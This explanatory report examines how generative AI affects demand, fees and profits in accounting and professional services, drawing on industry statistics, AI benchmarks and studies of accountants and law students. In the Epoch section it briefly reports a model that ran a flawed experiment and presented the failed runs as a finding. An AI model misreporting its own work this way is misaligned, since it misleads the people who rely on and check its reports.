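# Generative AI in accounting and other professional services: effects on expert demand, fees and profits

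## What do accounting and advisory firms sell, and how do they charge for it?

Accountants record, check and explain what an organisation earns, spends, owns and owes. Most organisations have their own employees do some of this work and buy the rest from outside firms. These firms are part of professional services, the sector in which trained experts sell work such as audits, tax advice, legal advice and consulting to clients. The firms mainly sell their people's time and judgement. Generative AI, software that produces text, code and calculations from instructions in ordinary language, can now do some of what those people do.

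Generative AI might lead clients to buy less expert help because they need less of it, or more because it has become cheaper. The money saved might stay with the client, go to the partners who own the firm, or reach the staff. Much of this depends on the kind of service and how the firm charges for it.

### The services and their buyers

All other accounting work draws on bookkeeping. Bookkeepers post each sale, bill and payment to the right account, produce the balance sheet and income statement, and look into any differences they find, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*. Large companies have whole departments for this, while a small one may employ a single bookkeeper or pay an outside firm to do the books every month. Tax law requires a business to keep records that support its tax return, but the business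 can choose who keeps them.

Companies and most households with an income must file tax returns, but they can prepare the returns themselves, use software or hire a professional.

An audit is different because the client cannot do it for itself. An outside accountant examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, an error or fraud large enough to change a reader's decisions. An audit required by law is called a statutory audit. American companies with publicly traded shares must file audited accounts every year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors* explains that any accountant who files a report with the SEC must be a Certified Public Accountant (CPA). Becoming one takes a national exam, a state licence and, in general, 150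 semester hours of college courses. Most private American companies have no such audit requirement. Britain requires audits of more private companies, though one can generally avoid an audit if it stays within two of three limits: £15 million of turnover, £7.5 million of assets and 50 employees.

The market for auditing large companies is concentrated. British firms earned £1.47 billion in 2024 from auditing "public interest entities", chiefly listed companies, banks and insurers, according to *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in Britain. The Big Four accounting networks (Deloitte, PwC, EY and KPMG) earned 91% of those fees, although smaller firms carried out 40% of the audits.

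Advisory work covers most of the rest, including planning how to reduce next year's tax, choosing an accounting system, valuing a business, and inspecting the books of a company the client wants to buy. Individuals buy advice on retirement or passing wealth to their children.

The most important distinction for demand is between compliance work, which a client must have done to meet a rule, and advisory work, which a client chooses to buy. Preparing a company's annual tax return is compliance work, while advising it on whether to lease or buy its delivery vans is advisory. Some services fall between the two. A monthly profit report may not be required by any rule, but it comes from the same books that support the tax return. A bank may require an audit as a condition of a loan, so the borrower must have one even if no law requires it.

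*The Advisory Skills Gap in Accounting* (O'Bannon, 2026), by the editor of a trade magazine for accountants, calls compliance work the traditional backbone of firms' revenue and says that automation and cheaper offshore labour have squeezed its margins for years. This pressure predates generative AI. Compliance work does have the advantage of being steady. The FRC reports that in 2024 EY's audit income in Britain rose 14% while its other income fell 5%. Audit income also grew at KPMG and Deloitte, while their other income was flat. The comparison is rough, because one year's figures can't explain the difference and the "other" category includes compulsory work such as tax returns.

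### One company's year

A hypothetical furniture retailer in the United States has 20 employees, two owners and $6 million in sales. It employs a bookkeeper and uses a local accounting firm for the rest of its accounting work.

Each month the bookkeeper carries out the month-end close, which turns the month's transactions into finished accounts. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for grading AI systems, sorts this work into four kinds. Data entry means posting bills, invoices and payments. Reconciliation means matching two sources and explaining any difference. The retailer's ledger shows $84,200 in the bank and the bank statement shows $86,700, and the $2,500 gap is a cheque that a supplier has not yet cashed. Schedules and accruals record costs in the month they belong to. December's electricity bill will not arrive until January, so the bookkeeper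 estimates it at $1,900 and records it in December. Variance analysis means finding out why, for example, delivery costs came in 18% over budget. Benchek and colleagues judge that tasks like these fill most of a bookkeeper's or junior accountant's job.

Four times a year, the retailer reports its employees' wages and the tax it has withheld from them, and it files sales tax returns with its state. By the end of January, it must give every employee a statement of the past year's pay. The accounting firm then adjusts the year's books, for instance to write down sofas that will sell only at a discount, and prepares the company's tax return, due in mid-March. The owners have chosen a legal form that puts the company's profit on their personal returns, so the firm prepares those too, for mid-April. The firm can request a six-month extension, and often does in a busy season.

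No law requires an audit of this company, but its bank wants outside assurance before it renews a loan. The bank accepts a review, a lighter check in which the accountant questions management and looks for figures that seem out of line but doesn't test the underlying documents. Everything the retailer has bought from the firm so far is compliance work. In October the owners ask the firm whether to buy two vans before the year ends, and in November they ask it to go through the books of a rival shop that has come up for sale. Both requests are optional, and in a bad year the owners probably wouldn't make them.

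### Who does the work inside a firm

New graduates join accounting firms as junior staff. With experience, they may become seniors, managers and eventually partners, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Partners own the firm and share its profit.

On the retailer's tax return, a junior gathers the documents, enters the figures, chases missing receipts and drafts the forms. A manager reviews the draft, resolves difficult questions, such as whether the new shop floor is a repair or an investment, and keeps the job within budget. The partner decides how aggressive a position to take where the tax law is unclear, talks to the owners, agrees the fee and takes responsibility for the result. Audit teams divide their work similarly. Juniors compare samples of invoices with delivery records, managers plan the tests and judge what any discrepancies mean, and the partner signs the opinion. In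 a very small firm one person may do all of this, while a large firm may have more ranks.

The ratio of staff to partners, called leverage, affects profit because partners keep the revenue their staff bring in beyond the cost of employing them. It also means that junior staff, who are still learning the profession, do most of the gathering, entering and matching of data, the work easiest to hand to software.

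### Three ways of charging

Suppose the retailer's tax work takes 40 hours: 28 by a junior billed at $100 an hour, 8 by a manager at $200 and 4 by a partner at $400. The bill comes to $6,000. The firm pays the junior $40 an hour and the manager $70, a total of $1,680, which leaves $4,320 for overheads and the partners. These figures are invented, but this way of staffing and billing work is ordinary. Now suppose an AI tool saves ten of the junior's hours.

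Under hourly billing, the retailer gains at once because its bill falls from $6,000 to $5,000. The firm saves at most $400 in pay, and only if it gives the junior other work or employs fewer juniors, so it is at least $600 worse off on this job. Unless it recovers the money by selling the ten hours to another client or raising its rates, the faster tool lowers its income.

With a fixed fee, the firm quotes $6,000 in advance and the retailer pays that however many hours the work takes. The firm now keeps the saving, which is $400 if it can cut its wage bill or $1,000 in new fees if another client buys the time. It also bears the cost if the job overruns. The fee is fixed only until the next quotation, when an owner who has read about AI may ask why it has not fallen. Many real contracts combine the two methods by setting a fee based on estimated hours and adding charges if the client's records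 are disorganized.

A value-based fee depends on what the work is worth to the client. Say the firm agrees to inspect the rival shop's books for $15,000 and finds that the seller has overvalued its stock by $150,000. The owners will hardly care whether that took 50 hours or 35. The firm benefits from the time it saves as long as the owners can't get an equally good answer for less from a competitor or a tool of their own. A value-based fee doesn't have to be a percentage of the result, and American professional rules forbid CPAs to charge audit or review clients that way. Value-based fees suit advisory work better than tax returns, which look much the same to the client whoever prepares them.

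Staff do not automatically gain under any of the three. A junior on a salary may go home earlier, get more interesting work or a larger bonus, or find that the firm hires fewer people next autumn. The partners decide this, within the limits set by competition for staff.

### Substitutes, complements and elasticity

Economists call a tool a substitute for expert work if it reduces how much of that work clients buy. If software matches a retailer's bank transactions and the owners stop paying an outside bookkeeper to do it, the software is a substitute. A complement raises the value of expert work, or how much of it clients buy. For example, a tool that reads all of a shop chain's leases in an afternoon may make it worthwhile for the first time to pay an accountant to advise on which ones to renegotiate. Whether a tool is a substitute or a complement depends on whose work it affects. The lease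 tool can be a substitute for the junior who used to read the leases and a complement to the manager who gives the advice.

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity clients buy rises when the price falls by 1%. If monthly bookkeeping becomes 10% cheaper and clients buy 5% more of it, the elasticity is 0.5 and their total spending falls by about 5.5%, because 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945. If they buy 20% more, the elasticity is 2 and spending rises by 8%. Elasticity must be close to zero for company tax returns across the whole market, since a company owes one federal income tax return a year at any price. It is plausibly higher for advisory work, because many small businesses now go without it.

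### The size of the industry

American firms in accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll took in about $219.9 billion in 2025, the sum of the four quarters in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Revenue for 5412* (5412 is the industry's code). Benchek and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly $700 billion for accounting worldwide. The American total includes payroll processing, which has long been largely a software business, so it overstates what clients spend on accountants.

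The industry's revenue is seasonal. It was $63.3 billion in the first quarter of 2025, which includes tax season, and $49.9 billion in the last quarter. Even in the first quarter, when families file their returns, businesses paid $49.3 billion, or 78% of the total, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Revenue from Businesses for 5412*. Households paid $11.9 billion (*Revenue from Households for 5412*) and governments paid $2.1 billion (*Revenue from Governments for 5412*).

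These firms had 1,128,300 employees in February 2026, seasonally adjusted, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Accounting, Tax Preparation, Bookkeeping, and Payroll Services*. That is around $195,000 of yearly revenue per job. The Bureau's unadjusted count fell from 1,196,800 jobs in February to 1,092,700 in May, after tax season had passed. Anyone looking for an effect of AI in unadjusted monthly job numbers could mistake this seasonal drop for one.

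Most accountants do not work in accounting firms. The United States had 1,579,800 jobs for accountants and auditors in 2024, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics places only 23% of them in accounting firms. The others work for government, banks, manufacturers and other employers, or for themselves. There were nearly as many bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, 1,532,400 in 2025. The Bureau reports median pay in May 2025 of $83,680 for accountants and auditors and $50,670 for the clerks. AI can change the demand for accountants even if no client dismisses its accounting firm, because companies may need fewer, or different, people in their own finance departments.

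### Work, hours and profit

Whether AI is good or bad for accountants depends on how much work clients buy, how many hours of human labour that work takes, and how much profit the firms make on it. People often answer one of these questions and assume that it settles the other two.

A firm that prepares 100 returns like the retailer's uses 4,000 hours, charges $600,000 and has $432,000 left after paying its staff. If the tool saves ten junior hours on each return and the firm keeps its clients, it does the same amount of work in 25% fewer hours. If the fixed fee also stays the same and the pay bill falls in line with the hours saved, the money left after paying staff rises 9% to $472,000.

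If the firm now cuts its fee to $4,800 and wins 20 clients from its rivals, it prepares 120 returns in 3,600 hours. That is 20% more returns in 10% fewer hours. What remains after pay falls 2% to $422,400, because the lower fee loses slightly more than the extra clients and saved wages add. The firm's business has grown, but the market has no new filers. The same 120 returns used to take the firm and its rivals 4,800 hours, so the human work on them has fallen by a quarter.

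## How much accounting work can AI do on its own?

The ten junior hours that the tool saved on the retailer's tax return were an assumption. The hours a real tool saves depend on how much of the work it gets right and how long people take to find and fix the rest.

AI systems passed accounting exams years ago. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four qualifications, including the CPA exam, according to Benchek and colleagues. But exam questions include the facts needed to answer them, while an accountant closing the books at month-end has to find the relevant facts in bank statements, contracts and spreadsheets, some of which contradict each other. The best systems of late 2026 get most details of this work right but complete few difficult tasks without a mistake.

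### Month-end work at ten fictional companies

The most detailed evidence comes from APEX-Accounting, a test published in July 2026 by Benchek and colleagues at Mercor, which sells expert-written data for training AI models, and Ramp, which sells AI software to accountants. Forty-two accounting experts with a median of 11 years' experience designed ten fictional companies, each frozen at a month-end. The tasks for each company draw on an average of about 73 files, in which the experts planted contradictions and traps.

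The experts then wrote 160 tasks, each with about 14 yes-or-no marking criteria. For each task, an AI agent (a model that works through a job in steps, using software tools) received a short request like one a manager might send, which didn't specify a method and usually didn't name any files. The agent could read and edit spreadsheets and documents, run code and use accounting software. A separate AI model marked the work and agreed with human experts 97% of the time.

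The tasks were hard but fair. Benchek and colleagues gave 20 of them to accountants who had not seen them before, and the accountants' answers differed from the official solutions on only 3 of 276 criteria.

Nine AI models attempted every task eight times. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on average, ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 (52.6%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (51.5%). The weakest model met 24.4%. Fully correct answers were much less common. Muse Spark 1.1 had the highest share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts (21.5%), and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share solved on all eight (2.6%). For 93 of the 160 tasks, no model produced a fully correct answer on any attempt.

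These figures understate how well the models would do on an ordinary month's work. Mercor started with 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models scored consistently high on them, and kept the companies whose tasks were hardest for the models.

### One task in detail

A public example concerns a fictional law firm in Philadelphia. A law firm often pays costs for a client and recovers them later. Until the client repays such an advance, the firm should record it as an asset, not an expense. The agent has to compare the firm's December list of these advances with its general ledger, the main record of all its accounts, and report any costs the firm has recorded in the wrong place.

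Benchek and colleagues publish part of one attempt by Muse Spark 1.1. The model located the list and the ledger, opened the supporting files and found that both showed a balance of zero. It confirmed three other balances and identified three mislabeled entries worth $2,950. It then reported that the accounts needed no adjustment. The attempt met 11 of the 24 criteria.

The central error in the task was that the firm had booked $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as an expense instead of an advance, which understated its profit for the year by the same amount. The model found the lawyers' bills but never opened the addendum that authorised the firm to recover the cost. It also took the matching zeros as a sign that nothing was missing, when they matched because the fees were missing from both places.

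This kind of mistake is hard to catch because the totals agree, the answer looks finished, and a reviewer who checks only the files the model used will find nothing wrong.

### Results by type of work, and the causes of failure

The best models did slightly worse on schedules and accruals, which usually take several steps and some judgement. Their scores on other kinds of task varied little. Even data entry was no easier than the rest, at least among tasks that Mercor had selected for difficulty.

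| Kind of work | Tasks | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | 61 | 59.4% | 52.8% | 55.3% |
| Data entry | 26 | 58.6% | 57.9% | 52.4% |
| Variance analysis | 28 | 56.8% | 57.2% | 50.2% |
| Schedules and accruals | 45 | 51.0% | 46.4% | 46.5% |

*Share of criteria met, averaged over three tries per task, July 2026.*

Benchek and colleagues also classified 74 poor attempts by these three models. In 53 of them (72%), the main fault was reasoning, meaning the model had the information but drew the wrong conclusion. Another ten came from missing information, as in the law firm's case, eight from misread instructions, three from poor planning and none from misusing the software.

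In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. In seven other cases, a model worked something out correctly, then dropped or contradicted it later in the same task. Junior accountants make such mistakes too, but they can ask if they are unsure whether a report counts as permission.

### Why partial credit and reliability give different pictures

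Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria but gave a fully correct answer on only 9.5% of its tries. If it had an independent 56.4% chance of meeting each criterion, it would get a task with 14 criteria fully right about once in 3,000 tries. To get half of such tasks fully right, it would need a 95% chance on each criterion. It did much better than once in 3,000 because its errors cluster. It gets some tasks entirely right, while on others one wrong choice of account can make it miss several criteria at once.

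Claude Fable 5 solved an average of 9.5% of the tasks per attempt. Over eight attempts at each task, it solved 20.1% at least once and 1.9% every time. The share solved at least once would have been 9.5% if it always succeeded on the same tasks, and about 55% if every task had the same chance of success. So it could solve about a fifth of the tasks, and it got those right a little less than half the time.

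The 1.9% is closest to the share of work a firm could hand over without any checking. The 20.1% is useful only if someone can recognise the correct answer among eight attempts. Partial credit matters when a person will repair the draft anyway, and even then its value depends on which parts are wrong. A draft that gets 20 small figures right but misses a $23,500 error may be less useful than one that catches the error but gets the small figures wrong.

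### Scores since July

Newer models score considerably higher. By late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led APEX-Accounting with 71.5%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 70.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 70.4%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The margins of error are about five points either way, so the three are effectively tied.

The 15-point rise over four months is approximate because the test has changed. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* describes a version that has 100 tasks instead of 160, averages scores over four tries instead of three, and penalizes answers that hedge between several possibilities. The main limitation is still that the best models complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

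Scores can rise quickly in neighbouring professions too. When *APEX-Agents* (2026) introduced a similar test in January, based on the work of investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, the best model passed 24.0% of the tasks on one try. By November the top score was 84.2%, although Mercor had revised that test as well. In September the most reliable model solved only 56.3% of the tasks on all four of its tries, according to Mercor (2026). Even that is far above anything in the July accounting results, which may therefore soon be out of date.

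### Tax and audit

AI's results on tax work depend heavily on how much of the job the test covers. On *TaxEval*, Vals AI's test of tax questions, the best model reached 80.38% in September 2026. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on it because scores had levelled off.

Calculating a tax return is harder for a model than answering questions about tax. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models all the information they needed for simplified American personal returns, and the best model got fewer than a third exactly right. The models read the wrong line of the tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged who qualified for deductions and credits. Ordinary tax software has done these calculations reliably for decades, so a firm would use a model to gather the inputs and the software to calculate the tax.

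Complete assignments remain difficult even with tools. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests include 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files, covering individuals, partnerships, estates and international tax. The agent must investigate the client's records and notice issues the client may have overlooked. It passes only if its work meets 95% of the marking scheme. In November 2026 the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. Gemini 4 Argon, the leader on month-end work, passed 3.2% and came ninth, so the best model for a firm's bookkeeping may not be the best for its tax returns.

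The evidence on auditing is thinner. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, combined the published accounts of large American companies with invented transactions and tested whether models could spot errors. The models could identify errors when they had the transaction records, but were weaker at explaining them and citing the accounting standard that applied. An auditor needs both to persuade a client to correct its accounts. *FinVerBench* (2026) puts errors of known size into figures from real company filings and includes clean statements to measure false alarms, which waste auditors' time. Both tests supply the records, so they cover only part of an audit.

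### A test on an employer's own work

Most of these tests come from companies that sell AI software or training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks weren't accounting, but the people who would have had to use the output graded it.

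In October the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee, but all of the output would still have needed revision or rejection (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In one task GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models under test. As with the law firm's matching zeros, the report looked complete but rested on a mistake. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models Epoch tested in November, which included those two newer ones, met the employee standard.

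Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and her co-authors expect other tasks to follow as models reach the full standard on each. If accounting develops the same way, firms will hand particular routines to AI one at a time, well before a model can do a bookkeeper's whole job.

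### What checking costs

Until then, someone has to check the output. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, reviewing an AI draft takes 15 minutes, and half the drafts are so poor that the person does the task from scratch. The average time is then 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes, a saving of 25%.

The saving depends heavily on the failure rate and the review time. If the person has to redo 90% of the drafts, about the share that Claude Fable 5 failed to get fully right in July, the average time is 69 minutes and using the AI wastes time. If the person redoes only 10%, the average is 21 minutes. If review takes 30 minutes because the reviewer has to open all the source files, there is no saving at a 50% failure rate. If the bad half need only small repairs that take 20 minutes, instead of a 60-minute redo, the average falls to 25 minutes.

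Now suppose that using AI raises the chance of an unnoticed error by one percentage point, and that such an error takes 100 hours to fix because the firm has to correct several months of accounts, amend a tax return and answer letters from the tax authority. One per cent of 100 hours is 60 minutes, so the expected time for the task rises to 105 minutes, compared with 60 by hand. Even an extra risk of one in 400 would cancel the original 15-minute saving. If AI instead caught errors that a tired junior would miss, it would save more than 15 minutes on average. The tests compare models with an answer key, not with the error rate of working accountants, so they can't show which case is more common.

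The saving also depends on who checks the AI's drafts. At the pay rates in the retailer's example, a junior's hour costs $40 and a manager's 15-minute review costs $17.50. If the manager would have reviewed the junior's work anyway, the task costs $57.50 by hand. With AI, it costs $17.50 for the manager's review plus an average of $28.75, because the junior redoes half the drafts and the manager reviews them again. The total is $46.25, a saving of 20%. If the firm would not otherwise have had a manager review the work, the cost falls only from $40 to $37.50.

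The AI itself usually costs less, though not always. When Benchek and colleagues allowed up to $50 of computing per task, Claude Fable 5 cost $32.36 on average, nearly as much as the junior's hour. Muse Spark 1.1 cost $5.25 and scored within four points of Claude Fable 5.

### What the tests leave out

APEX-Accounting covers bookkeeping and the month-end close. It excludes tax, audit, the combined accounts of company groups, work in several currencies and most of the contact with other people that fills an accountant's day. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask a question, partly because there were too few of them. The retailer's junior spends part of every tax season chasing receipts. An agent that guesses what a missing receipt showed could do well on a test with complete files but badly with a real client. Columbia University's DAPLab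 is building *TaxBench*, a tax test that will measure whether agents ask for missing information.

The tests also leave out the software that firms build around a model, an objection raised in Accounting Today's *'AI can't do accounting' benchmarks are asking the wrong question*. This is a good objection to TaxCalcBench, where adding a tax calculator would remove many of the errors. It is weaker against APEX-Accounting, whose agents already had accounting software and failed mainly through poor reasoning. Benchek and colleagues also ran eight of the models inside a system that Ramp helped design for accounting, and scores rose by only 1.2 percentage points on average.

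That system was not Ramp's commercial product. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, note that the comparison left out the product's accounting skills, memory of earlier work, links to a company's other systems, and controls. Memory could help with errors that come from not knowing a client's habits. Some controls would help less. Accounting software can reject an entry whose debits and credits don't balance, but the law firm's $23,500 entry balanced even though it was in the wrong account. Catching that error would take a rule that sends every outside lawyer's bill to someone who has read the client's agreement.

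## What changes when accountants work with AI?

An accountant working with an AI tool can supply what the tool lacks, such as the knowledge that a client has just signed a new agreement, while the tool does much of the sorting and typing. Tests of a model working alone don't measure how the accountant uses the time saved or how many of the tool's mistakes the accountant notices, and the result depends on both.

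Most of the evidence on accountants comes from comparing those who use AI with those who don't. These comparisons cover real work for real clients, but the two groups may have differed before anyone used AI. Experiments that assign the tool at random avoid this problem, but they are usually short and use set tasks, and the best recent ones have tested law students.

### A survey and 79 sets of books

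For *Human + AI in Accounting*, Choi and Xie (2026) surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized companies. They worked with a company that sells AI software to accounting firms. The software mainly classifies transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts, according to their project summary, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*. If the furniture retailer paid $310 to a tyre shop, for example, such software might propose "vehicle repairs" and leave the accountant to accept or change it.

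The survey ran in November 2024 and March 2025. It asked about three consecutive workweeks: how many clients the accountants saw, how many hours they billed, how they divided their time and how they used AI. The accountants were not a cross-section of the profession, because nine worked for the researchers' partner firm and nearly all the others used its software, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes the working paper at length. Even so, only about 10% used AI in their daily routines, and another 10% had never tried it, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The daily users were about 28 of the 277 accountants, so any result that depends on them rests on a small group.

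| Measure | AI users compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Clients supported in a week | 55% more |
| Distinct clients | No significant difference |
| Billable hours | 21% more |
| Share of working time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower, for extensive users |
| Time to close the month's books | 7.5 days shorter |
| Number of ledger accounts in use | 12% more |

*Main results of Choi and Xie's study.*

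### Did AI cause these differences?

All six rows compare people or companies that use AI with others that don't, without random assignment. A firm that buys AI software early may also have better managers, newer systems and clients who send their receipts on time. Causation could also run the other way. Accountants with too much to do have the strongest reason to try a tool that saves time, and they would report more client work than their colleagues even if they didn't use it.

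When Choi and Xie first publicly registered their project, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting* (2024), they planned to study all their questions through a randomised trial. The revised registration of April 2025, *Human + AI in Accounting*, relies on the partner firm's data instead and acknowledges that the accounting firms in it had chosen to use AI. To address this self-selection, it adds a smaller experiment in which a coin flip would decide whether each recruited accountant worked with or without AI. Choi and Xie planned to have 50 accountants in each group and survey another 200.

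The researchers also planned to make use of the fact that users got the software at different times. If one company gets it in January and another in June, the researchers can compare how the time each takes to close its books changes between January and May. Permanent differences between the companies then cancel out. The method still fails if the first company hired a better bookkeeper in the same month that it bought the software.

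In a pilot version of the experiment, accountants randomly assigned to work with AI sorted transactions into accounts faster and more accurately than those without it. This is the best evidence in the study that the tool itself improved the work, although Choi and Xie call the analysis preliminary. The pilot covered one kind of task, so it is much stronger evidence that AI speeds up transaction coding than that it lets an accountant handle 55% more clients a week.

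### More client work, but perhaps the same clients

AI users did not have significantly more distinct clients, according to CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* (2025), so the 55% figure should not be read as 55% more customers. Suppose two accountants each have 20 clients. One works for 8 of them in a typical week, while the other uses AI and works for 12. The AI user serves 50% more clients each week, but both still have 20 clients. In a survey of this size, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the numbers were equal, but it gives no support to the idea that AI users had built much larger practices.

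The 21% rise in billable hours is harder to interpret. Accountants reported it themselves, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*. If an accountant serves 55% more clients per week and bills 21% more hours, the hours billed per client served in a week fall by about 22% (1.21 / 1.55 = 0.78), which makes AI look like a substitute for the accountant's time. But if the accountant has the same 20 clients all year, the average client pays for 21% more hours over the year, which makes AI look like a complement.

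Choi and Xie think that AI helps accountants turn time they could not previously bill into work for clients. The time saved on data entry probably can't explain the whole 21% difference in billable hours. For extensive users, the saving is 8.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 hours of a 40-hour week. Even if they billed every freed hour, that would be a 21% increase only for someone who had been billing fewer than 17 hours a week. An accountant who bills 30 hours would need to add more than six. The rest would have to come from longer weeks, savings on other tasks, or a difference that existed before the accountants used AI.

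The saving in data entry is still large relative to the task. If data entry took 30% of an accountant's week, a drop of 8.5 points would take it to 21.5%, a cut of more than a quarter. AI users spent correspondingly more time communicating with clients and checking quality. Clients might value both more than typing, but using AI also creates checking work. An accountant who spends an extra hour a week looking for the software's mistakes would report the same shift from data entry to quality assurance as one who now has time to do a more careful job.

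### Faster closes and more detailed ledgers

The accountants took about 22 days on average to close a month's books. AI users finished 7.5 days sooner, which would cut the close to about 14 days. A retailer's owners, for example, would learn in mid-January, instead of around the 22nd, that December's delivery costs had run over budget.

The 7.5-day difference is in calendar days, which are a poor measure of hours worked. Much of a month-end close is spent waiting for a supplier's bill or a client's reply, so a firm could finish a week sooner by starting earlier, without saving an hour of work. Software that records transactions as they arrive could have this effect, because it leaves less to do at the end of the month. Companies with tidy records can also close faster and are easier to automate, so some of the difference may be due to the client rather than the software.

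The 12% increase in detail refers to the number of separate accounts in which a company records its transactions. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff* (Murray, 2025) explains that AI users might separate bonuses, benefits and meals instead of putting all staff costs under payroll. This can help an owner see why staff costs rose. But detail is a weak measure of accuracy. The law firm's $23,500 of lawyers' fees would have been in the wrong place however many accounts the ledger had. Choi and Xie say that better reporting also depends on good input data, active management of errors and careful supervision.

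Early findings from another project point to a similar risk. AI summaries can save accountants time but lose important context, according to the University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively*.

### Experience and the software's confidence scores

Experienced accountants gained more from the software than juniors did. An accountant with one standard deviation more experience also used AI 6% more for sorting transactions and 3% less for accruals. This looks like good judgement, since the leading models scored worst on accruals and schedules when Benchek and colleagues tested them on their own.

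The software attaches a confidence score to its suggestions, and senior accountants were more likely to step in when the score was low. Murray reports that junior staff tended to accept suggestions even when the software had marked them as uncertain. But MIT Sloan quotes the researchers' finding that accountants in general still tended to follow the software when it proposed conflicting categories for an uncertain transaction.

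An invented example shows how much this habit can matter. Software sorts 1,000 payments in a month. It assigns high confidence to 900 and gets 1% of those wrong, which is 9 errors. It assigns low confidence to the other 100 and gets 30 wrong. A junior who accepts everything leaves 39 errors in the books. A senior who checks only the 100 low-confidence payments and corrects all 30 errors leaves 9. At two minutes per payment, the senior's review takes a little over three hours, while checking all 1,000 would take 33. Checking 100 payments at random would take just as long but find only about four errors.

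The confidence score is useful only if it is low where the software is likely to be wrong. An error that is consistent with every file the software has opened, like the law firm's matching zeros, may get a high score, and the senior may then miss it in review. The accountants seem to understand this risk. In the survey, 62% worried about AI errors, compared with 43% who worried about data security and 37% who worried about their jobs.

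### What the randomised trials add

In a well-known 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants to work with or without GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% higher. On a task chosen because the model would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Like the junior accountant, they had trouble telling the tool's wrong suggestions from its right ones.

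A trial with law students found large gains in speed from GPT-4 but only slight and uneven gains in quality. The weakest students improved the most, according to Jonathan Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. (Jonathan Choi is not the accounting researcher.)

Later tools improved quality as well. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned upper-level law students to work with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. The 127 students completed six assignments, such as analysing a complaint and writing a persuasive letter. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), describes these assignments as typical work for a junior associate, a lawyer in the first years at a firm.

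On five of the six assignments, students finished 12% to 28% faster with o1-preview and 14% to 37% faster with Vincent AI, according to LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), which reports on the preprint. Students also scored higher on four assignments, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Neither tool improved the drafting of a non-disclosure agreement, the trial's only transactional assignment.

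The gains in accuracy were less consistent. Work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations (invented cases or facts), while work done with Vincent AI, which bases its answers on documents retrieved from a legal database, contained 3. In the published version, Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations. A retrieval tool for accountants could similarly point to the contract or invoice behind each entry, though it would still have to find the right one.

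Schwarcz and colleagues also report that productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five tasks. These gains must include more than speed, because cutting the time for a task by 12% to 37% raises output per hour by only 14% to 59%. For example, someone who finishes a 100-minute task in 63 minutes can do about 1.6 times as much work per hour. The rest of the gain presumably reflects better marks.

A further trial examined whether AI weakens lawyers' own reasoning. Schwarcz had come to see this as the technology's biggest risk, he explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*. For *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026), he and three colleagues tested about 100 law students, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Early help from AI seemed to give students a better understanding of the problem, which carried over into later work. In the last phase,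 every student used AI to revise a memo. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*.

Weaker students gained more from AI in both kinds of trial with law students, but in Choi and Xie's study experienced accountants gained more. This may be because the work differs. A law student with a fixed set of documents can get a competent draft from the tool, which helps most if the student could not have written one. An accountant coding thousands of payments needs experience to know which of the tool's suggestions to reject. The accounting result is less certain than the legal one because nobody randomised who used AI or for which tasks.

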